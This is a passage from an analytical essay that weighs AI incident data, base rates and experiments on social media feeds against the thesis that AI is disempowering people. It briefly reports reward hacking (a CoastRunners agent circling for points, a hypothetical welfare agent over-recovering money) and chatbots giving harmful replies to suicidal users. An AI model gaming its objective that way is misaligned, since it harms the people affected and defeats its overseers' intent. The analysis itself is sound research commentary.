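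Self-driving incidents, by contrast, came in bursts that died down within a year. Abraham and colleagues suggest that this is because a few companies run the cars under government permits, so a regulator can call the company and stop a fleet. Anonymous users, however, had copied the deepfake programs thousands of times before any authority took an interest, and nobody can recall them all. If this explanation is correct, deepfakes are a small example of a technology that institutions cannot take back.

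The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Deepfakes have no equivalent of the California collision reports that revealed the problem with the self-driving data, so nobody can check the result in the same way. Abraham and colleagues still found the jump when they varied their model's settings, but it could still depend on what reporters and submitters decided to cover. The adjustments also matter a good deal. The database had its highest monthly average, 13.2 incidents, from February to September 2025, but a finer breakdown puts the adjusted level for those months close to the long-run average because the number of bookmarks had also grown. The label for the period since 2022 also depends on the classification scheme. It is "endemic unmitigated" in the paper's main analysis but "endemic mitigated" under the paper's own six-phase rules.

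The study also describes how a claim can gain authority as others repeat it. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale that ended with "study finds". Abraham and colleagues were uneasy that the headline called an informal post a study.

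### Amazon's hiring tool

Retelling has had a similar effect on the best-known example of a biased hiring tool. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), the original Reuters report, relied on five people familiar with the project. From 2014 a team at Amazon built programs that scored job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men. They marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. By 2015 the company had realized that the scores for technical jobs weren't gender-neutral. Its engineers removed those particular effects but couldn't be sure that no others would appear, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

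Retellings tend to omit that the tool performed poorly in general. According to Dastin's sources, it often recommended unqualified people and its results were close to random. Retellings also tend to omit that Dastin calls the tool experimental and that its influence on hiring is unclear. Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". The sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied solely on them, and Amazon didn't dispute that they had looked. Dastin's report doesn't identify any woman who lost a job because of the tool, or estimate how many might have.

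The full title of Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* also says that the tool discriminated against women. A reader would naturally picture software turning women away for three years, although the summary beneath the title calls the tool a "botched experiment". In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, the civil-rights lawyer Rachel Goodman writes that the tool "disadvantaged" candidates from certain women's colleges. That is a fair description of the scores, but the original report left open whether they affected anyone's career.

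The story is a fairly reassuring precedent, since a company found a fault in its own software and abandoned it. But the public learned of this only because insiders talked to a reporter, more than a year after the team had gone. Goodman and other critics told Dastin that suing over automated hiring could be extremely difficult, because applicants might never know that an employer had used it. Dastin also mentions several companies that were going ahead with similar products. The famous case involves a tool that its owner abandoned, so it provides very little evidence about the tools that stayed in use.

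### The strike on a school in Minab

The cause of even a widely known event can remain unsettled. During the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), reports that Maven, Palantir's military system that uses AI, had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press accounts citing American officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

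Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings by November 26.

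These accounts can both be true. Software can work as designed and a person can approve every target, while the pace leaves that person no real chance to notice that the intelligence is old. If the investigation found this, the case would be far more relevant to the thesis than a software fault would, because it would show people keeping a role on paper after losing the ability to perform it. If it found that officers had used an out-of-date list that would have misled them without any AI, the case would have little to do with the thesis. The number of children killed is the same under either finding, so it doesn't show how relevant the case is. Nobody outside the investigation can yet say which description is closer to the truth, so citing Minab as a case of AI taking over human judgment assumes the answer.

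### What never becomes an incident

Selection seems to favor people who warn of disempowerment, since the cases that reach the public are more dramatic than the average failure. But it also works against them, because the disempowerment thesis is about slow, diffuse and systemic change, and Mengesha and colleagues consider harms of that kind the least likely to enter a database.

Even with more reporters, a collection of AI failures would probably miss some of the changes that could lead to disempowerment. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm "event" in which an AI system is implicated. If a tax office replaced most of its clerks with software over eight years, and the software made fewer mistakes and pleased taxpayers, there would be no event, victim or failure to report. Yet Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of change, because the state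 would then need fewer people who could refuse an order.

Incident databases record some of the relevant changes, though apparently not many. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with the filings in which companies must disclose material risks to American investors. Only 40 of the 1,901, about 2%, concerned the centralization of power, and 169 fell into the broader class of harms to society, which also includes disinformation and damage to the information ecosystem.

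For 98% of those 169 incidents, the company's filings never disclosed that type of risk, either before the incident or in the next filing. Across all types of harm, companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues contrast two incidents from November 2024, both involving Google's parent company, Alphabet. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings had warned investors about the type of risk in the first incident but not the second. The chatbot's reply is more shocking, but the search changes are much more relevant to whether people can steer their culture, because they show a company's power to make a country's independent press hard to find.

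The 40 entries don't prove that there is a large hidden problem. Investors' filings exist to describe risks to investors, so they can be expected to omit harms to everyone else. The sample also leaves out companies that don't file with the American securities regulator, which at the time included OpenAI. Power-related incidents may also be scarce because AI hasn't yet centralized much power, and the databases can't be used to tell whether this is the reason or whether such incidents went unrecorded. A rising count of incidents isn't a measure of lost control, since the count would rise anyway with more AI and more reporters. The small number of entries about power isn't good evidence against the thesis either, because a database of this kind would probably contain few of them even if the thesis were true. Appealing to unrecorded harms doesn't support the thesis, since the ordinary-technology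 view also predicts plenty of harms that never make the news.

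## Missing base rates

Even a complete record of AI failures wouldn't show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. The annual AI Index, from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), publishes yearly totals from the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) put the total for 2024 at 233, up 56.4% from 149 in 2023, and *Responsible AI* (2026) put the 2025 total at 362.

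*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) calls these totals "severe underestimates" and takes the rising curve as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check it. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* attributes the same rise to "a broader presence of these systems in real-world settings". Williams and Scurrell are probably right that the totals are too low, but undercounting doesn't show whether the true number is rising, flat or falling.

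### Three factors in one count

Mengesha et al. and Abraham et al. both point out that a count of incidents combines three quantities. Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, measured in uses, decisions, people or miles. The harm rate is how often such an opportunity ends in harm. The reporting share is the proportion of harms that pass the filters and enter the database.

incidents recorded = exposure × harm rate × reporting share

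Between 2023 and 2025, the count grew by a factor of 2.43. Any set of changes whose factors multiply to 2.43 would explain that growth equally well.

| Invented explanation | Exposure | Harm rate | Reporting share | Incidents recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI more | × 2.43 | × 1 | × 1 | × 2.43 |
| AI does harm more often | × 1 | × 2.43 | × 1 | × 2.43 |
| Reporters pay more attention | × 1 | × 1 | × 2.43 | × 2.43 |
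| AI does harm much less often, but people use it far more | × 9 | × 0.27 | × 1 | × 2.43 |
| AI does harm somewhat less often, people use it far more, and reporters lose interest | × 9 | × 0.54 | × 0.5 | × 2.43 |

A survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey at least has a rough denominator, the number of organizations surveyed. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organizations reported at least one AI incident. Among those organizations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Either their AI became less reliable or they used more of it, and the survey data can't distinguish between the two.

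### Asking a question with a denominator

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for separating the factors. The analyst first writes a question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For the welfare office, the question might be, "Among families whose benefit claims the software scored, how many did the office wrongly accuse of fraud each year?" Replacing "scored" with "flagged as suspicious" would give a much higher rate for the same scandal. The method is useful largely because it makes the analyst choose a denominator openly.

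The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best source is a direct measurement, such as crash reports that companies must file. If none exists, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains.

Comparing two periods removes some errors, but only if the share of harms that is recorded stays roughly constant. If 10% of harms are recorded in both periods, the missing 90% doesn't affect the trend.

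The two trends together place the question in one of four categories:

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

A question can't be classified if the data can't establish both directions. One example is wrongful arrests after a mistaken facial-recognition match. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases a year in the United States from 2022 to 2024. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches over roughly five years, but nobody systematically counts the searches by state and local police, who run most of them. Nobody knows how many wrongful arrests never reached a court or a newspaper, either. The documented cases therefore can't show how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest, or whether the risk is growing.

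Mengesha and colleagues also abstain from a judgment on deepfake investment scams and on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms. Attackers don't disclose their attempts, and victims have little reason to report the ones that fail, so the number of attempts is unknown. A writer who cites a rising number of successful scams as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous is making an assumption about the number of attempts, which these researchers looked for and couldn't find.

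### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when American users seek support. Incident reports alone suggest a sharp increase. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and the estimated number of harms in those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries that each covered many cases, one of which was based on OpenAI's own statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

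Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their main estimate from usage figures. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to their estimate of weekly American users of all chatbots, which grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. From OpenAI's tests, they also estimated that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

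| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.67 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The last figure is 1.67 divided by 3. (The paper prints it as 3 divided by 1.67, but its answer, 0.55, is about right.) The harm rate fell by almost half while exposure tripled, so the classification is "mitigating", even though the total number of bad responses rose by two thirds.

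To reach their estimate, Mengesha and colleagues treat ChatGPT's users and answers as typical of all chatbots, although OpenAI's share of users was shrinking. They also apply a percentage from October 2025 to the previous 21 months. OpenAI's tests used "challenging" conversations, so the 60% and 33% may be too high for ordinary ones. The averages may also hide the people at greatest risk. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, who are drawn to companion apps such as Character.AI, where chatbots play characters and tend to agree with the user.

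Another, less obvious weakness is that the number of bad responses was calculated by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's percentages. The falling rate is therefore essentially OpenAI's account of its own improvement, averaged over the months. It isn't independent evidence that chatbots in general became safer.

To express their uncertainty, the researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. A program then drew many values from these ranges and classified each result, giving a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". These weights are only as reliable as the assumed ranges, which the researchers call rough. The program also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers computed one from the other. For American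 self-driving cars, where a regulator collects the crash reports, the weight on "mitigating" was 91%. Reported incidents nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but estimated mileage more than tripled.

Yearly totals can also hide a reversal. Mengesha and colleagues' inputs imply that chatbots gave a bad response in about 31,000 conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%). The number rose with usage until newer models arrived in mid-2025, and by that December it had fallen to about 29,000 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). So 2025 had more bad responses in total than 2024, but it may have ended with no more harm per week than in January 2024. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

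### Incidents per use across the industry

Road-safety researchers can divide deaths by miles driven, and a similar rate for AI as a whole would be very useful. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 study of how insurers could cover AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues tried to build one for general-purpose AI. Their incident index averages four series: relevant entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, safety disclosures from OpenAI, and safety disclosures from Anthropic. Their usage index combines the number of users, the number of messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending.

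From 2023 to 2025 the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions.

They trust the direction of this result but not much else. Three yearly figures are too few for a statistical test. The incident index, which they consider the weaker of the two, combines harms that happened, misuse that companies stopped, and allegations that courts haven't decided. The ratio also doesn't measure how large the risk is or how widely the losses are spread.

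Changes in reporting can also distort the ratio. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing proportion of failures because routine failures are no longer news. That would lower the ratio even if AI were no safer. Other biases raise it, since a company that invests in detecting misuse will find more of it. The study's only comparison within a single company is much less encouraging than the overall figure. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about an eighth. The fall may have been so small because detection improved, or because the rate of harm barely changed.

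An average over three fairly calm years is also a poor way to estimate the risk of rare disasters. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of firms on the same day. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025. The number of incidents per use could keep falling even as the worst ones become more severe.

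### What people would have done instead

Even an accurate harm rate doesn't show what would have happened without the system. If software wrongly accuses 2% of families, clerks doing the same job might have wrongly accused 1% or 5%. Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis should subtract the harm a system prevents by replacing something else.

Self-driving cars offer the best-developed comparison. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or roughly 180 in total. A list of those crashes would look very alarming on its own. The company estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,020 injury crashes, or 3.77 per million miles, which makes the rate for Waymo's cars 82% lower.

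Waymo did this analysis itself, although it used crash reports that a federal regulator requires and publishes the data for others to check. About 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The human rate also varies widely by place, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, which is why Waymo advises against using a national average. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' related concern that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer on those roads is strong, but it can't be extended to driving in general, let alone to welfare offices.

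Comparisons are much rarer for decisions about people, and the algorithm doesn't always do better. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The recruiters looked for candidates to contact about 58,765 jobs. For each job, software first recommended a list of candidates, which the recruiter could use or ignore before searching the database by hand. Kaya and Bogers measured whether qualified women and qualified men had an equal chance of selection. The recruiters' own lists were fairer than the software's, and the fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more people.

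The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on how hard the job seemed to fill, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photos and gender, which gave its recruiters fewer chances to discriminate than most. The same software might have compared better with recruiters who could see a woman's name. Still, unlike the story of Amazon's abandoned tool, the study supports critics of automated hiring by showing that software did worse than the people it might replace.

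The comparison is harder to make in courts. Judges in the United States often see a computed risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns whether the person would have committed a crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research and finds mixed results on whether the scores predict better than judges do. It also shows how high accuracy can mislead when the base rate is low. If fewer than 5% of the people arrested go on to reoffend, a program that predicts nobody will is more than 95% accurate but identifies none of the people who do.

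A better prediction doesn't guarantee a better decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk-scoring tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges frequently override them. The harm from a biased score, or the benefit from an accurate one, may therefore be smaller than its error rate suggests. Anyone who cites a flawed risk score as a case of machines taking over the courts needs to show that judges followed it.

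### When a low rate excuses a large harm

Critics of AI companies have good reason to distrust rates. Four million bad responses to people who may be thinking of suicide would be appalling whether they made up 33% of such conversations or 3%. Companies can also choose a flattering denominator. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT responded badly in 8% of these conversations in late 2025. Since only 0.15% of users have such a conversation in a given week, the same failures affect about one weekly user in 8,300. Both figures are correct, but the second seems negligible because it also counts the users who had no such conversation.

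The critics are largely right when the question is what to do. The total determines how many people need help or compensation, and a regulator has no reason to wait for the rate to rise before acting. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a "mitigating" label can accompany large and growing harm, so nobody should read it without the underlying estimates. A falling rate doesn't excuse a company that could have prevented the remaining cases cheaply.

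The total number of harms is much less useful for judging the thesis. If harm grows only because more people use AI, both the thesis and the ordinary-technology view would lead us to expect it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Suppose a welfare office receives a million claims a year. At first its software scores 100,000 of them and gets 2% wrong, which is 2,000 mistakes. Later it scores all of them and gets 0.5% wrong, which is 5,000. A critic and the vendor can then both cite accurate figures, because mistakes have more than doubled while the error rate has fallen by three quarters. The change most relevant to the thesis is that the software now scores every claim, though that doesn't establish whether voters can still change how the office works.

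## Narrow tools and general agents

Even software that scores every benefit claim does only one of a benefits office's jobs. It doesn't interview families, argue with the ministry about the budget or decide what to do after an appeal. The disempowerment thesis is about AI that could do all of those things. Anyone who cites the scoring software as evidence for the thesis therefore assumes that whatever went wrong with the software would also go wrong with a very different kind of system. People rarely defend this assumption, perhaps because they call both kinds of system AI.

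### Degrees of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat the difference as a matter of degree. They list four characteristics that tend to give a system more agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without anyone specifying how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
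- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic, and the user wouldn't be able to specify which papers were relevant. A factory robot can run for a long time without an operator and still lack agency in their sense, because it affects only the product it is making. They don't mean that an agentic system is conscious, and they hold people responsible for what it does.

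Real products vary, but the four characteristics distinguish three kinds of system roughly as follows:

| | Benefit-scoring model | Social media feed | Language-model agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low: officials choose the question and often the inputs | Moderate: engineers choose a measure of success, and training determines the ranking | High: a user can state a goal and leave the method open |
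| Directness of impact | Varies: a clerk may review the score, or it may trigger a demand for money | High: nobody reviews the ranking before a user sees it | High if it can submit forms or run code without approval |
| Goal-directedness | Low: it estimates a probability | High: it ranks posts to increase engagement | High within the task |
| Long-term planning | None | Low to moderate: some platforms train for long-run engagement | High: each step builds on earlier ones |

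When Chan and colleagues wrote about agents in 2023, researchers had already studied automated decisions in courts, hospitals and public services at length. Chan and colleagues present their work as a continuation of that research because many of the harms overlap. They still treat agents as a separate subject, because an agent receives a task without instructions for doing it and because systems that act in open-ended settings over long periods were not yet widely available to the public. Agents have since become common, so the comparison matters more now.

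### Lessons from a benefit-scoring model

How useful a benefits scandal is as evidence about general agents depends on five differences between the two kinds of system: how many tasks the system covers, how many steps it takes, whether it can fill a person's role, whether the danger comes from it working badly or working well, and how easily people can withdraw it.

A scoring model covers one task, so its faults are usually confined to that task. If it treats frequent changes of address as a sign of fraud, it harms families who move often, but nobody would expect the same fault in the office's payroll. The technical lesson from such a fault doesn't carry over to a general agent, but a lesson about the institution might. An office that makes families prove their innocence when a score is wrong could do the same when an agent is wrong, and with an agent that rule could apply to much more of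 the office's work.

The number of steps in a task affects both how errors arise and how people find them. A scoring model produces a number that an auditor can check against the facts of the claim. An agent might request records, interpret the reply, write to the family and start recovering money. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, it would complete a 100-step task without error only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). An agent that catches its own mistakes would do much better, so a one-step tool's error rate is a poor guide to an agent's, which could be higher or lower.

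The problem of explaining decisions does carry over from narrow tools to general agents. Chan and colleagues point out that analyzing a single decision probably isn't enough to understand the plan behind a long series of them. They cite the philosopher Seth Lazar's argument that people who govern themselves need to know why decisions are made, not only what was decided. Families who can't find out why they received a high fraud score already have this problem, and an agent that makes a hundred connected decisions could worsen it.

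The lesson is weakest on the replacement of people. A scandal about software that chooses which files to open is poor evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' third claim, that people lose control as institutions stop needing them. Such software takes over one judgment and leaves the caseworker in the job, although it may make overruling the computer harder. The caseworker can still hear a family's explanation, warn a manager that a rule is producing nonsense, refuse an order or go on strike. The implicit control that Kulveit and colleagues describe depends on this ability to object and refuse.

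Benefit scandals also happen because the software, or the rule around it, does the job badly, while the disempowerment thesis describes what would happen if software did the job well. The victims, lawsuits and political embarrassment caused by a bad tool give an office reasons to keep staff it might let go if the tool worked. On this point, the scandals may even be evidence against the thesis, since people would remain necessary for longer if many tools were bad.

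But some failures would persist in more competent systems. Chan and colleagues mention a program that engineers trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It left the course and circled endlessly, earning a high score without finishing the race. This is called reward hacking, and it can get worse as systems improve, because more capable systems are better at finding such loopholes. If a welfare office rewarded its software for the amount of money recovered, a more capable system might recover more from people who owed nothing. A scandal caused by a bad target is therefore more relevant to general agents than one caused by a bad prediction.

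The last difference is ease of withdrawal. An office that still has clerks can abandon a score and have them choose files by hand. Amazon could disband the team behind its hiring tool because recruiters were still doing the recruiting. But if an agent had run an office for eight years, most of the people who knew the work would have left, and the office would have to rebuild its staff before it could switch the agent off. The easy withdrawal of a scoring model is therefore weak evidence that agents will be easy to withdraw. Difficulty withdrawing one would be more informative, because a government that can't get rid of a narrow tool that everyone agrees is faulty probably won't do better with an agent it depends on.

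### Russell's argument about feeds

Social media feeds are a harder case than benefit scores. A feed is a narrow tool because it only ranks posts, but it reaches enormous numbers of people directly, and its owner trains it toward a measurable objective. People often cite feeds as examples of machines that already steer the public.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a well-known version of this argument in his book *Human Compatible*. Platforms typically design their algorithms to maximize the probability that users click on what they are shown. Russell argues that changing users to make them more predictable works better than the obvious approach of showing them things they already like, because it is easier to pick items that predictable users are likely to click on. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm learns to make people more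 extreme. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and then extrapolates: "Now imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do."

The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* quotes this passage. Its writer accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubts that present ones do, because making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it could be lost in the noise or be tiny compared with the gain from serving existing tastes. The writer also distinguishes new information from new preferences. If a feed introduces someone to a YouTube channel and they then watch every new video, they have become more predictable without their preferences changing.

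An invented example shows what the dispute turns on. A platform shows a user three batches of 100 posts. Posts that match the user's current tastes earn 10 clicks per batch, or 30 in total. More extreme posts in the first batch earn only 6 clicks, but if they change the user, each later batch earns 14, for a total of 34. A system that engineers train on the next batch alone would match current tastes, because 10 is more than 6. One that they train on the total might learn to change the user. But suppose the change works on only a proportion *p* of users and the others keep clicking at the old rate. The average total is then

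6 + 2 × [14*p* + 10(1 − *p*)] = 26 + 8*p*

This exceeds 30 only if *p* is greater than one half. Russell's conclusion therefore requires a system trained on long-run results and a fairly reliable method of changing people.

There is some evidence for the first requirement. Chan and colleagues report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify have deployed recommenders based on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a system for the results of its actions, often over many steps. They also cite theoretical work showing that recommenders with long time horizons have incentives to change users' preferences and beliefs, though this doesn't establish that the recommenders succeed in doing so. They add that many harms people attribute to social media don't involve such systems, and that measuring the problem in real products remains difficult.

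*From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) divides the feedback loop between a person and their feed into three links. What people engage with affects what the feed shows them, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with next. Researchers have found evidence for each link in at least one setting, but the effects tend to be small or depend on context. The studies measure different things, so together they don't provide evidence for the complete loop. The algorithm determines only the first link, while the other two depend on psychology and the rest of a person's life.

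### The 2020 election experiments

The largest experiments on feeds took place during the 2020 US presidential election, in a partnership between Meta and outside academics. For three months, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first, and compared them with users who kept the normal algorithm. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. But the change had no significant effect on their political knowledge, positions on issues, or affective polarization (hostility toward the opposing party).

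Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea of echo chambers on 23,377 Facebook users. For three months they ranked posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the treatment group's feeds. These sources supplied 36.2% of what that group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.) One possible reason is that most of Facebook isn't about politics. For the median user, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed and news 6.7%.

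Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, summarizes another of the partnership's experiments, which removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. Those users saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, but their polarization didn't change detectably either. Iyer also quotes Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the partnership's rigor. Wagner called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but said Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers."

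In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later pointed out a more specific problem. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to reduce misinformation about voter fraud, so the control group's feed was unusual for part of the experiment. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. The emergency changes may account for much of the algorithm's apparent advantage. This criticism mainly concerns exposure to misinformation, and it is less clear whether the results on polarization would have been different.

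Meta could use the emergency changes to adjust what a large part of the country saw, and could later undo them, so the feed was clearly still under human control. But the public still doesn't know exactly when most of the changes happened or what they did. According to some Facebook employees, the company dropped them for the sake of growth.

### Two experiments on X

More recent experiments have found political effects. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X without the company's help. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four of them. In the summer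 of 2024, 1,256 participants had three days of their usual feed and then seven days of treatment.

For some participants, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed, which cut their exposure by 91% compared with a control group. Afterward, they rated members of the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. For others, the extension inserted additional flagged posts, and they gave ratings 2.48 degrees colder than their own control group did. Each shift is equivalent to roughly three years of change in American attitudes, according to the preprint. While scrolling, participants also reported less anger and sadness if they saw fewer of these posts and more if they saw extra ones, but surveys after the experiment showed no lasting effect on emotions. Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed any change in their experience of X.

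These results show that a feed can change how people feel about their opponents within a week, but not that X's own algorithm was doing so, because the researchers chose which posts to move. Flagged posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, and moving them had no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. This is some evidence against the theory that a platform has to spread hostility to keep its users. But political posts did draw more engagement than nonpolitical ones, so Piccardi and colleagues think that ranking by engagement probably amplifies hostile posts along with other political posts.

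In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested the algorithm as X had built it. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and the rest had used the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately. The figures below are percentage-point differences from users who stayed on their original feed.

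| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Chose policy priorities that Republicans favor | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

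Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects, but switching it off had no significant effects. A small sample doesn't explain this difference, since the comparison for switching it off included about three times as many people. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organizations and 27% more from political activists, and it promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. Some people who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. Users who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw much of the same material. This could also help explain why the Meta experiments, which took the algorithm away from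 people already using it, found so little.

Another possible explanation is that users who began on the chronological feed, having deliberately rejected the default, differ from other users in ways that the researchers couldn't measure. The main comparison also rests on only 1,206 people, and the effects seem to come from Republicans and independents. The average shift across all the questions about policy and current events was 0.12 standard deviations. This effect is real but small, about the smallest that Nyhan and colleagues could have ruled out for their own measures.

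### What the feed experiments leave open

None of these experiments measured whether users became easier to predict, so none tests Russell's mechanism. The asymmetry on X does show that a feed had a lasting effect on people's choices. But a user who discovers an activist and keeps following that person is much like the YouTube viewer in the blog post, whose information changed but whose preferences may not have.

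The experiments also compare people who have different feeds but live in the same society. If politicians and newspapers have become angrier because anger does well online, both groups experience the result, so comparing them can't reveal it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) similarly notes that Guess and colleagues' experiment wasn't designed to show how ranking algorithms change what people post. The 2025 study found that users had a worse view of their political opponents after reading posts chosen by an engagement-based algorithm than after reading a chronological selection, but it asked them straight after each post.

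An experiment of seven weeks or three months would also miss effects that build up over many years. It might miss large effects on a few people too, which Stray and colleagues warn can disappear in an average. These are good reasons not to conclude that feeds are harmless, but a writer who relies on such effects still has to show that they exist.

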